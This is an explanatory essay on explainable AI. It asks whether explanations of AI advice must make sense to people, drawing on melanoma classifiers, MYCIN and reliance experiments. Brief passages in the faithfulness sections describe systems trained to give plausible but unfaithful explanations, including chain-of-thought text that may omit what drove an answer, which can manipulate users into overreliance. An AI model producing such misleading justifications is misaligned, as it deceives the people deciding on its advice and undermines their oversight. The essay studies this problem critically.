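# Must explanations make sense to people for AI advice to be useful?

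## What makes an explanation of AI advice meaningful

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides whether to refuse it. A program scores a photograph of a mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and a dermatologist decides whether to remove the mole. The advice often comes with an explanation of why the system produced it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops these explanations and tests them on people.

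Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term AI-advised decision making for when a system recommends something about one case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision using the recommendation, any explanation and the case itself. Explanations are also used to debug or audit models, and one that helps an engineer may be of little help to someone deciding about one mole. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers commonly claim explanations lead to better decisions. Whether they do, and whether they must first make sense to the person, depends a good deal on what "make sense" and "useful" mean, and researchers use both terms loosely.

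### One mole, two explanations

Suppose the program gives the mole a high melanoma score. A system-generated explanation of that score is an account drawn from the system's own workings and in its own terms. In older rule-following software it might be a rule trace, the list of rules that led to the output. It might be a table of feature weights, the numbers that set how far each input pushes the result up or down. For photographs it is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map: the same image with the parts that most influenced the output highlighted. (Heatmaps work on text too, with words in place of pixels.)

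An explanation is human-meaningful if the recipient can understand it and connect it to reasons they recognise as relevant to the question. For a dermatologist, an example might be "irregular pigment network at the lower left edge".

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a doctor has to interpret a heatmap, which shows only where the pixels that influenced an AI system's score are. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, she expects to find a genuine sign of melanoma there. If she finds one, she will assume the system used it, although the heatmap doesn't confirm this. If she finds none, she doesn't know what the score is based on. If the highlighted area also includes a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, she can't tell whether that or the sign of melanoma influenced the score. Chanda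 and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and they built a system that gives its reasons in dermatologists' vocabulary to close it.

An explanation can be both system-generated and human-meaningful, because the first term describes its origin and the second its fit to a recipient. A short rule trace in clinical language, for example, could qualify as both. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) draws a similar distinction. He uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to someone with a decision to make. One of his examples is a car's check-engine light. The mechanism is that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow, but to the driver the light means that the car needs a mechanic.

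### Three senses of "meaningful"

Studies use "meaningful" for at least three different things without separating them. Lawyers also use the word in their own sense, in rules on what people may learn about automated decisions.

In one sense, an explanation is meaningful if its intended recipient understands it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US standards agency NIST, uses this definition. By this definition, a table of coefficients can be meaningful to a developer but not to a patient. Phillips and colleagues also want developers to consider whether an explanation is relevant to the question at hand, so even their definition leans towards something more than comprehension.

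An explanation can also be called meaningful when it resembles the reasons a person would give. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way, defining it as alignment with human logic. "The score is high because of the purple ink beside the mole" is easy to understand, but no dermatologist would offer it as a reason to suspect cancer.

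In the remaining sense, an explanation is meaningful when it bears on the decision. Broniatowski imagines a system that advises a doctor against prescribing antibiotics for a sore throat. The system could list its coefficients and show that they add up to a 5–10% probability of bacterial illness. Or it could state that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects, and could harm others if used unnecessarily. A doctor might understand both explanations, but the second connects directly to her decision whether to prescribe.

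Fok and Weld set a stricter test, verifiability, which is how far an explanation lets the recipient check whether the advice is correct. They illustrate it with a maze. The system answers that a path to the exit exists and draws the path. Tracing the line takes seconds, while solving the maze from scratch might take minutes. A faulty path, however, doesn't prove that no good one exists. Explanations in the same format can differ in verifiability. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader confirm the answer "Ulm", but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may turn against the film in the last line.

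An explanation can be easy to understand but unhelpful. "Melanomas are often asymmetrical" is clear, and a dermatologist might well say it, but it doesn't help her assess a particular mole unless the explanation also includes a claim about that mole's shape. A placebic explanation is the extreme case. It has the form of a reason and anyone can understand it, but it adds no information, as in "the system recommends removal because its analysis indicated removal".

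### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what produced the system's output. This differs from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object that researchers often conflate the two.

Surgical ink can mislead these programs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined its effect on a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The markings raised the classifier's melanoma scores for harmless moles, and with them the rate of false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). Suppose ink caused the high score in our example. A heatmap that highlights the ink is faithful,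 but the doctor will find it implausible as a reason for suspecting cancer. If a written explanation instead cites an irregular pigment network, it is plausible but unfaithful, because the pigment did not affect the score. Plausible but unfaithful explanations can easily arise in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to write text justifying the model's decision. This training favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

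Plausibility also varies with the reader. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) defines a plausible explanation as one that fits what a particular person expects in a particular context. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a system's highlights match those drawn by people, or by asking people directly.

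People's opinions don't help measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could judge this would already have to understand the model, and would hardly need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. One is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that a heatmap marks as important and checks whether the output changes. If the melanoma score doesn't change after someone edits out the ink, the heatmap wrongly highlighted the ink.

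The same caution applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many produce intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. It reads like someone thinking aloud, so a reader may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an explanation of any kind, including a chain of thought, is such a record, since fluent text can leave out computations that influenced the output.

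Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the reasons carry legal weight. Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. For example, someone solving a maze can check a suggested path without knowing how the software found it. Both positions seem right for their own examples, but the mole doesn't fit neatly with either. The doctor cannot confirm a melanoma the way she could check a path through a maze, and a faithful report that the model's score came from ink may be the best warning she gets.

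Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights always misrepresent the model, but users would still do better with them because highlighted punctuation looks silly and appears only when the answer is wrong.

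### What "useful" can mean

Studies of explained advice measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while leaving another alone or making it worse.

Perceived accuracy is how often a person believes the system is right, which may differ from its actual accuracy. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, since a person short of time may follow a system they distrust. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

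Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

A made-up example shows how the measures can differ. A person makes 100 decisions about whether to remove a mole, and the advice is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer. Without explanations, the person follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The person therefore makes 72 correct decisions by following advice and 8 by rejecting it, for a total of 80, the same as the system would have made alone.

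If a persuasive explanation raises the rates at which the person follows correct and incorrect advice to 95% and 80%, the person reports more trust and follows more advice, but still gets 76 + 4 = 80 cases right. If the explanation is instead one the person can check, and it moves the original rates to 95% and 40%, the person gets 76 + 12 = 88 right.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | All advice followed |
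|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Checkable explanation | 76 | 12 | 88 | 84 |

In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *r* the rate at which the person follows right advice and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice, then

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

With *p* at 0.8, an extra point of *r* raises the score four times as much as an extra point of *w* lowers it. The persuasive explanation raised *r* by 5 points and *w* by 20, so the score did not change. But the person got worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between *r* and *w* fell from 30 points to 15, and overreliance rose from 12 cases to 16. A study would miss this decline if it reported only accuracy. It would also miss the benefit of the checkable explanation if it reported only how often people followed the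 advice, because that total is 84 both with the checkable explanation and with no explanation.

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions in which the AI's advice is right for seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations could get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions right, depending on which seven. They also prove that someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong can expect, at best, to match the system's accuracy.

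Appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When most advice is right, following advice more often in general can be enough to improve the score.

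Appropriate reliance and accuracy diverge further when there are more than two options. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes, one 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, with advice that is right only 10% of the time but easy to check. Both follow the advice exactly when it is right. Their accuracy rises only to 82% and 55%, because after rejecting a wrong answer they still have to find the correct one.

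Fok and Weld have a deeper objection to grading reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications are identical, and both come with advice that the borrower will repay. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in the first case and as overreliance in the second, though the loan officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead grade reliance by whether the system was more likely than the person to be right. That seems fairer for a single decision, but luck matters less over hundreds of cases, so grading by outcomes becomes easier to defend.

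### The claims in dispute

People who call for meaningful explanations usually have several claims in mind. The first is that people need such explanations in order to trust advice. A study by Sergeeva and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They asked 300 people in the United States to rate health statements, then showed some of them a verdict that the statement was likely true or false, with no explanation. More than half moved their rating towards the verdict, although half the verdicts were wrong by design. However, the study measured reliance, and people may rely on advice that they would not say they trust.

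Another claim is that meaningful explanations are necessary for better decisions. This would be false if advice with no explanation, or with a heatmap that made no sense to people, reliably raised their correct decisions from 80 to 88. The last claim is that meaningful explanations are sufficient, either for trust or for better decisions. The persuasive explanation in the table shows how they could gain people's trust without improving their decisions.

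The answer may depend on what "meaningful" means. If a meaningful explanation is one that lets a person check the advice, then it is enough to improve decisions almost by definition, and Fok and Weld admit that their theory may look self-evident. If the person only has to understand the explanation, or would have given the same reasons, then whether it improves decisions is an empirical question about human behaviour, because a clear explanation in a dermatologist's own words can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

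## Why explanations might need to fit the person who receives them

In the 1970s, researchers first encountered the difference between explanations that a system generates and explanations that are meaningful to people. They were building expert systems, which gave advice by following rules collected from human specialists. One of these, Stanford University's MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. It asked the doctor questions about the patient, and the doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY.

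Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts and non-experts alike to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. By the time of Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991), researchers generally agreed that a system had to explain its reasoning to be useful at all. In a 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe, summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), 146 physicians said they strongly wanted systems that would explain their advice, tailor the explanation to the doctor's background and follow a doctor's reasoning as far as possible. They did not think such systems had to be perfectly accurate. These questionnaire answers show what doctors wanted, but they don't establish what would have helped them.

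### What MYCIN could not explain

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. After a third, it displays the rule behind the questions: if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for *E. coli* (weighted 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

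This rule trace is faithful because it shows the rules the program was running. But it doesn't explain to a doctor what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Nobody had put that into MYCIN, so typing WHY repeatedly would not reveal it. The program could only treat WHY as a request for the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served.

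Clancey noticed the problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His standard example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote a few months after joining the project, in which he puzzled over why such a simple rule was so hard to understand.

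Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, the program tried them in the order people had typed them in. So the faithful answer to "Why did you ask about this first?" was often that somebody had entered one rule before another, which is no help to a doctor.

Clancey points out that an explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and there is no natural place to stop. Most people are satisfied once they hear about its effect on teeth. He concludes that a satisfying explanation must connect with concepts the recipient already has, so the right amount of detail depends on their prior knowledge and purpose. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in terms of how infections usually develop. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of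 meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection. The reader still had to supply the remaining steps, including how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

However, an explanation can be false even if it connects with what people know and helps them remember a correct rule. In an example from Clancey, medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid.

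William Swartout reached a similar conclusion in 1983 while working on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. A trace could show that the program lowered the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high, but not that calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The programmers had used that fact to design the program but left it out of the code, so the trace couldn't include it. Swartout built a system called XPLAIN, which generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so, so that it could justify each step.

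Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought that traces of a system's reasoning suited the engineers who maintained it far better than the people who used it. They thought an effective explanation for a user often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and include additional information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem with its own process. For example, if a program considers thirty diagnoses in an arbitrary order and settles on the nineteenth, a reconstructed explanation could skip the search and present the three findings that best support that diagnosis.

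A good doctor would explain it that way, and a colleague would probably want to hear it. But this also makes the explanation less closely tied to the process that produced the advice. If the program reached its conclusion through a faulty rule, a separate process might still find three respectable findings to cite. In the 1970s, Clancey thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He later called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret why someone wrote a rule, and improve it, without proving it right.

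### An experiment with auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995) noted in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was little evidence on whether explanations affected users' confidence in expert systems. They tested three kinds of explanation on twenty practising auditors. A trace listed the steps the system took to reach a conclusion. A justification gave the causal argument or rationale for each step. A strategy explanation described the system's overall plan for using its knowledge.

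*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a study in which auditors, all with more than six years' experience, read six conclusions about a hypothetical medical products company. The system that gave the conclusions was a simulation, and the researchers wrote its output. The auditors rated how far they believed each conclusion, chose an explanation to look at, and rated the conclusion again. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most. The auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time on them, so they seem to have valued traces even though justifications persuaded them more.

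This is early but weak support for the claim that people find advice more acceptable when they get a reason for it. Twenty people rated six conclusions, which gives at most 120 pairs of ratings. Nobody rated the conclusions a second time without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from thinking again. The auditors also chose what to read, so those who opened a justification for a given conclusion may have differed from those who opened a trace.

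More importantly, the experiment measured belief, so if a conclusion had been wrong, the same rise in belief would have been a step towards overreliance. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion is also hardest to catch in those fields.

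A smaller body of work from the same period did measure performance. Berry and Broadbent (1987), whose experiment *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* also summarises, had university students work out which of several factories was polluting a river, while a computer suggested which pollutants to test for. Students who could ask the computer "why" during the task did better than students who got no explanation. This is evidence that explanations can help people decide, at least when they get them at the moment they have a question. It doesn't show that the explanations had to be of a particular kind, because the comparison was only with having none.

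### The argument from everyday explanation

The modern case for human-meaningful explanations draws mainly on research into how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject from the social sciences. He complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. Put together with what its supporters usually hope for, the argument has five premises:

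1. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
2. They expect to hear one or two causes, and not everything that contributed.
3. They make sense of an explanation by connecting it to what they already know.
4. They expect the same of explanations from machines.
5. People who can make sense of an explanation are better at telling right advice from wrong.

Only the last premise is about correct decisions. The others are about whether an explanation answers the person's question and leaves them satisfied.

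The evidence that people think in contrasts is fairly good. In one experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that people's gaze followed the path one ball would have taken. Miller calls the alternative a person has in mind the foil, and an explanation that works for one foil can be useless for another. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. "It has eight legs" is a good answer to why the program labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, since beetles have six. If someone asks why it labelled another picture a bee instead of a fly, legs don't help. In Miller's table of features, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, and differ only in the stinger and the number of wings. A list of feature weights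 might still put legs at the top, because the number of legs is so useful for ruling out spiders. That list would be faithful to the model but wouldn't explain why the program chose bee over fly.

Explainers can hardly avoid selecting causes, because almost any event has more than anyone could list. Adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A statistical pattern rarely satisfies them as an explanation unless it comes with a cause for the pattern.

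For the third premise, Miller describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge in which the explainer draws on what they think the other person believes. The psychologist Denis Hilton had developed this idea in 1990, in *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation*. He treated explanations as part of a conversation, so they should follow its usual rules of being truthful, being relevant, and not telling people what they already know. A dermatologist and a patient asking about the same mole would therefore need different answers, but a heatmap shows them both the same picture.

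It is less certain that all this applies to machines. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. That seems plausible for a chatbot but less so for a melanoma score, which a dermatologist may treat more like a blood test.

The psychology gives little direct support to the last premise, and some of it suggests the opposite. Miller himself says that biases influence which causes people select, and that people don't always consider the most likely explanation the best one. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave people symptoms that either one disease or a combination of two could explain. People favoured the single disease, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence about how common the diseases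 were before they changed their minds. A system designed to give explanations that people like could exploit this preference for simplicity just as easily when its diagnosis is wrong.

According to cognitive fit theory, a related idea, people solve problems better when information comes in a form that suits the task. Miller has since moved somewhat away from explaining single recommendations, and proposes that AI systems present evidence for and against several options.

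### When a convincing explanation should change a decision

A little arithmetic shows what the last premise needs. Take a doctor who has no opinion of her own about a mole and receives advice that is right in a share *p* of cases. Call *a* the share of right advice that comes with an explanation she finds convincing, and *b* the share of wrong advice that does. When she sees a convincing explanation, the chance that the advice is right is

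*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *p* is 0.8 and both *a* and *b* are 0.9, the chance that the advice is right is still 0.8 after she reads a convincing explanation. The explanations convince her 90% of the time whether the advice is right or wrong, so they don't help her tell which it is. If *b* falls to 0.3, a convincing explanation raises the chance to 0.92, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 0.36. She then gets 86 decisions out of 100 right, instead of 80, if she follows the advice only when the explanation convinces her.

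Making explanations easier to understand, or closer to how a dermatologist talks, will raise *a*, but this will help her decisions only if *b* doesn't rise too.

A gap between *a* and *b* isn't always enough. She gains by rejecting advice with an unconvincing explanation only if most of that advice is wrong, which requires

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*(1 − *a*).

With *p* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.9, *b* has to be below 0.6. If the system's accuracy is 0.95, no value of *b* is low enough. Even if she found the explanation for every piece of wrong advice unconvincing, she would lose more by rejecting right advice than she gained by rejecting wrong advice. But missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, and this calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A doubtful explanation for leaving a mole alone could therefore still be a good reason to remove it.

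According to three rival positions, fitting an explanation to its recipient is not what matters most. The positions differ on where useful information about the advice should come from.

### Faithfulness first

In these terms, Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations concerns *b*. If developers reward a system for explanations that people find convincing, it will learn to produce them for wrong advice as well. In *Why Is Plausibility Surprisingly Problematic as an XAI Criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) likewise warn that pursuing plausibility leads to misleading explanations that manipulate users. They object to scoring heatmaps by how well they match experts' markings, because human explanations are not the ground truth for what a model did.

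Faithful explanations could also help people decide, because when a model is wrong for a strange reason, a faithful explanation will look strange and make people suspicious at the right moment. This depends on errors having strange causes. A model can base its advice on a real pigment network but misjudge it, and then a faithful explanation will look reasonable. The opposite failure occurred with MYCIN, where the true explanation for the order of its questions looked odd even when its advice was sound.

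An experiment would count against the position if people who received faithful explanations caught wrong advice no more often than people who received plausible, unfaithful ones. That result would weaken the case for faithful explanations as an aid to decisions, but not the case for them in a court or an audit, where people need to know the actual basis of a decision whether or not it helps them predict anything.

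### Verifiability

Fok and Weld argue that the field has put too much effort into describing models, when people need evidence about the case to check the advice against. The old expert systems fit this view surprisingly well. A MYCIN trace was a poor account of medicine, but it let a doctor check the facts the program had used. If somebody had entered a patient's age as 7 instead of 70, she could spot the mistake in seconds from the tetracycline rule in the trace. The justification, that the rule protects children's teeth, would not reveal that mistake, but it would help her judge whether the rule should hold for a child with a life-threatening infection that no other drug will treat. She could not judge that from the trace alone.

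The theory is close to true by definition, but its testable part is the prediction that explanations should not improve people's decisions if people can't use them to check the advice. Reliable gains from such explanations would count against the theory. Those gains might arise if people saw many explained cases and gradually learned where the system tends to go wrong, even though they could never confirm a single answer. If an explanation made checking quick and people still followed wrong advice as often as before, being able to check would not be enough, and people would also need a reason to do it. Researchers would have to measure how long checking takes before they look at anyone's decisions, because otherwise the theory could be made to fit any result.

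### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London denies that doctors need an explanation at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin, and lithium for mood disorders, for decades before anyone understood how they worked. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and test its accuracy. Clancey's experience with MYCIN supports this view. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

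In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of current methods. They argue that existing techniques are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy explanations of individual decisions, partly because a person still has to guess what a highlighted region means. They prefer thorough testing on varied groups of patients, and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors. The arithmetic above also supports their case, because the more accurate a system becomes, the better an explanation has to separate right advice from wrong before anyone should act on that explanation.

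However, a doctor has to decide about an individual patient, and a model's accuracy on test cases doesn't show whether it is right about that patient. The melanoma classifier that made errors on moles marked with surgical ink had already been approved, and a heatmap concentrated on the ink would have given a dermatologist a reason to doubt its score. London could fairly reply that better testing would include inked moles, but testers can only include the problems they have thought of.

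An experiment could test whether knowing a system's accuracy is enough for doctors to use its advice well. One group of doctors would receive the advice and the system's tested accuracy, and a second group would also receive an explanation. Some cases would differ from those in the original accuracy tests. If the second group rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, the explanation would have helped them judge the advice in a way the accuracy figure could not.

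## How people judge a system whose reasons make no sense to them

Nourani and colleagues tested whether people judge a system's accuracy only by how often it is right or are also influenced by its explanations. They had people watch a system work and then asked them how accurate it was. They fixed the number of right and wrong answers in advance, so any difference in judgment between people who had seen the same number of mistakes but different explanations would have to come from the explanations.

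### Cats, dogs and highlighted trees

Sixty university students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs, one at a time, each with a label from a simulated classification system. The system labelled 38 of the 40 photographs correctly (95%) for some students and 28 (70%) for others.

Some students saw only the photograph and its label. Others also saw a copy of the photograph with red boxes over the features people use to tell cats from dogs, such as the eyes, ears and snout. The remaining students saw a copy with boxes over background trees or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen other people had rated the boxes beforehand, and the researchers redrew or dropped any that did not come across as intended.

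The students had to say whether they agreed with each label, so they could hardly overlook the mistakes. Nourani and colleagues then measured perceived accuracy in two ways. First, they asked the students whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs, shown without labels or boxes. The share of "yes" answers was the implicit measure. The students then estimated the system's accuracy directly, on a scale from 0 to 100. For both measures, the researchers analysed the difference between the student's figure and the accuracy the student had seen.

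Students who saw boxes on trees and fur underestimated the system on both measures, whether it was right 95% or 70% of the time.

| | Predictions for 50 new photographs | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanation type on error | F(2, 54) = 12.29, p < 0.001, η² = 0.285 | F(2, 54) = 4.48, p < 0.05, η² = 0.130 |
| Effect of the system's actual accuracy on error | F(1, 54) = 7.51, p < 0.01, η² = 0.087 | F(1, 54) = 5.31, p < 0.05, η² = 0.077 |
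| Senseless boxes compared with no boxes | Lower, p < 0.001 | Lower, p < 0.05 |
| Senseless boxes compared with sensible boxes | Lower, p < 0.01 | No significant difference reported |

F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. The p-value is the chance of an F at least that large if the factor had no effect, and η² is the share of the variation in students' errors associated with the factor. Explanation type accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in errors for the predictions, but only 13% for the direct estimates.

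Students who saw sensible boxes, on eyes and ears, judged the system about as accurate as students who saw no boxes, whose estimates were already close to the truth. These students therefore did not need a meaningful explanation to think well of the system, and only the senseless explanations changed their opinion. However, only about twenty students saw each type of explanation, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The system was also 95% accurate, so students could not have overestimated its accuracy by much.

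*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), an experiment on an AI assistant built into an online platform, also found little benefit from giving a reason. A brief rationale had almost no effect on how intelligent people thought the assistant was, even though 75.4% of those who received it reported seeing it. The study didn't measure whether they found the rationale useful, so a better one might have impressed them more.

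### How far the result goes

Nourani and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than the history of its results. They didn't measure trust, and they subtracted the system's actual accuracy from the students' estimates of it before analysing them. Suppose students had rated the 95% system 20 points higher than the 70% system. Their estimates would have followed the record closely, but the analysis would have picked up only the 5 points by which they fell short of the true 25-point gap. The small η² for actual accuracy therefore reflects a tendency to overestimate the weaker system and underestimate the stronger one, and doesn't show that students ignored the record.

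The researchers also drew the boxes by hand to make the sensible explanations clearly different from the senseless ones. A real heatmap method would probably show the same person some sensible highlights, some odd ones and many in between, and it isn't clear how people would combine these into an overall judgment.

The students also didn't need the system's help, because they could see for themselves whether a photograph showed a cat. No decision depended on the label, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have followed the system's advice less often or made worse decisions. But the easy task makes the result more striking in one respect, because the students saw every mistake the system made and still rated it lower for relying on trees. A dermatologist often won't learn for weeks whether a melanoma score was right, so an odd explanation might affect her judgment of the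 system even more.

### Bad reasons and unreadable ones

The students could easily see from the boxes what the system had supposedly looked at, and it seemed a poor way to recognise a dog. An explanation can also make no sense because people can't read it at all, and they may react to that quite differently.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed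 numbers without labels. Participants then ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, by their confidence that it could do its job, and by their willingness to give it another chance after a failure.

Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. Across both groups and all five qualities, its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, and that robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that displayed numbers.

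The rankings for intelligence didn't follow this order. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare announcements, but they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. People without AI training preferred the announcements to the numbers on every other quality, but showed no preference among the robots on intelligence. One wrote that they considered the robot intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

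Many AI students also thought the numbers would help them find faults in the robot, even when they had no idea what the numbers meant. The numbers were the robot's estimates of the future reward from each available move, so they could show which move the robot rated highest, but not why. A small minority of the students worked this out.

All three robots chose their moves using these numbers, so the display that people found hardest to understand was also the most faithful to how the robots chose. The popular commentary came from a separate program that produced plausible reasons in the style of a person thinking aloud. Ehsan and colleagues would keep such commentary for people who want to know the purpose of a move, and would add the numbers for anyone who needs to find a fault.

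People may have preferred the robot that gave reasons partly for other qualities, since it made jokes and they said they liked its personality and wanted it to succeed. The comparison between AI students and online workers is also weaker than it looks, because Ehsan and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to study AI. The two groups were similar in age and education but may have differed in other ways. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers above one that gave no reasons, but because rankings are relative, this doesn't show that they would have thought it less clever if it had stayed silent.

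Still, the two experiments together suggest that people think less of a system when they can see that its reason is bad, but have nothing specific to object to when they can't understand the reason. Some take the difficulty as a sign of sophistication. A table of feature weights could therefore impress a patient but worry a statistician who notices that one weight has the wrong sign.

### Permission to look inside

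A government that uses an algorithm to make decisions about citizens can be open about it by letting people inspect the algorithm or by giving reasons they can understand. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) called these accessibility and explainability, and compared them in two scenarios. One was a refused visa, where officials have little room for judgement, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more.

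Understandable reasons affected trust more than access to the algorithm did. They also somewhat affected people's trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects differed between the visa and welfare scenarios, so it is hard to state a general rule.

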